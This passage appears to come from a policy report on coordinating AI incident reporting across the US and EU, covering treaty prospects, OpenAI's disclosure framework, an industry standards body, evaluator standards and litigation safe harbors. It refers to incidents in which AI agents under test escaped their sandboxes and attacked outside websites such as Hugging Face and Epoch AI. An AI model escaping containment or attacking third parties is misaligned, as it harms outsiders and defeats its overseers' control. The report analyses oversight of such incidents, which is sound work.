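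A binding treaty would also need the consent of the United States, which may refuse. A formal treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, although presidents make many international agreements without such a vote. At a military AI summit, about a third of the countries attending agreed to a declaration on its use in war, but the United States and China did not (Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). Attendees said that transatlantic tensions had made some countries hesitate. That decision concerned weapons and is little direct evidence of how countries would handle civilian incidents. Still, an oversight body without the US would lack authority in the country where OpenAI and Anthropic train and test their models.

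### Standards set by the industry

Companies can write disclosure standards faster than governments can negotiate them. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define such standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had treated the wiki incident as misalignment and the Hugging Face incident as a security matter, so the wiki incident did not go through its process for security breaches, even though agents had used an outsider's website in both cases.

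OpenAI's framework, published on 16 September, lets any employee flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three disclosure tracks. OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally include complex cases involving third parties, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think the company has wrongly decided not to disclose a case.

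The firmest deadlines thus apply to cases in which outsiders are least likely to be involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall on the slow track, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Officials in Brussels and Washington can read public disclosures without an agreement, which is one advantage over confidential reports. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

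OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Those penalties matter because federal law requires most brokers to belong, and a government regulator supervises FINRA itself. Without such a law, membership in an AI body would be voluntary, and companies could leave.

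Evaluators need standards too, since outside testers caused several of the 2026 incidents. In October, agents under test at the firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the live website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organisations published accounts voluntarily. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. The consent standard would be difficult to apply to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never planned to involve Hugging Face. Monitoring that stopped the test when agents first left the sandbox would have been more useful.

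### Political and practical obstacles

The United States and the EU are quarrelling over the EU's power to regulate American technology companies. The dispute has centred on rules for online platforms and digital markets, which the Trump administration considers unfair to American firms and, in some cases, a form of censorship. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely linked to the platform rules, from the country. The AI Act is a separate law, but the same Commission department enforces it, so a US agency that helped the Commission build a case against OpenAI could expect criticism at home.

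Technical cooperation might survive this dispute more easily than joint enforcement. Sharing a warning about how agents escape a sandbox protects both American and European companies, and it does not require the US government to endorse a fine. The secrecy of the White House testing framework is still an obstacle, because the Commission cannot tell what information American agencies have promised developers to keep confidential.

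Both sides are also short of resources. The AI Office's safety unit has around 40 staff. Gailmard and colleagues put the 2024 budget of CAISI's predecessor at $10 million, compared with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. A joint system could save work if the two sides divided technical analysis between them, but someone would first have to build it. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

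Companies' fear of litigation may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on the company's own publications, makes this a practical concern. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly.

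CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on cyber incident reporting, already protects cyberattack victims that report to CISA. Their reports generally cannot be used as evidence in court, and neither can documents created solely to prepare them, though plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying records by other means. Applying the same rule to AI developers would protect their reports while leaving OpenAI liable for what its agents did. The protection would also have to work across borders, because an EU promise not to use a report against a company would not stop a US court from admitting a copy.

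### The case against close coordination

A common standard could end up only as strict as the less willing side would accept. If the US and the EU had adopted California's definition in 2026, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face to anyone. A common definition could also become hard to change, since both sides would have to agree to every revision. The Financial Stability Board's approach reduces this risk by standardising the reporting form and leaving each country free to require more reports, but companies could still lobby to turn the common minimum into a maximum.

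Wider sharing also increases the danger of leaks, because each new recipient would be another target for spies and criminals. A useful report on the Hugging Face incident would explain how the agents escaped and which weaknesses they exploited. Authorities could circulate a short warning first and limit the technical details to a few specialists until companies had repaired the flaws. This approach works for software vulnerabilities but less well for a model's behaviour since, as Wei and Heim observe, developers cannot simply patch a tendency that appears only some of the time. The details might remain dangerous as long as similar models were in use.

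Separate inquiries can also catch errors that a single one would miss. METR, for example, corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. A joint team might have accepted that explanation in July and investigated no further. It might also have softened its findings to satisfy both governments.

Regulators can coordinate closely and still reach different verdicts. Under Annex 13, countries that take part in an air accident investigation can comment on the draft report and have their disagreements attached to the final one. The Commission and an American agency could likewise preserve and examine the same transcripts, then publish different conclusions about whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests in June.
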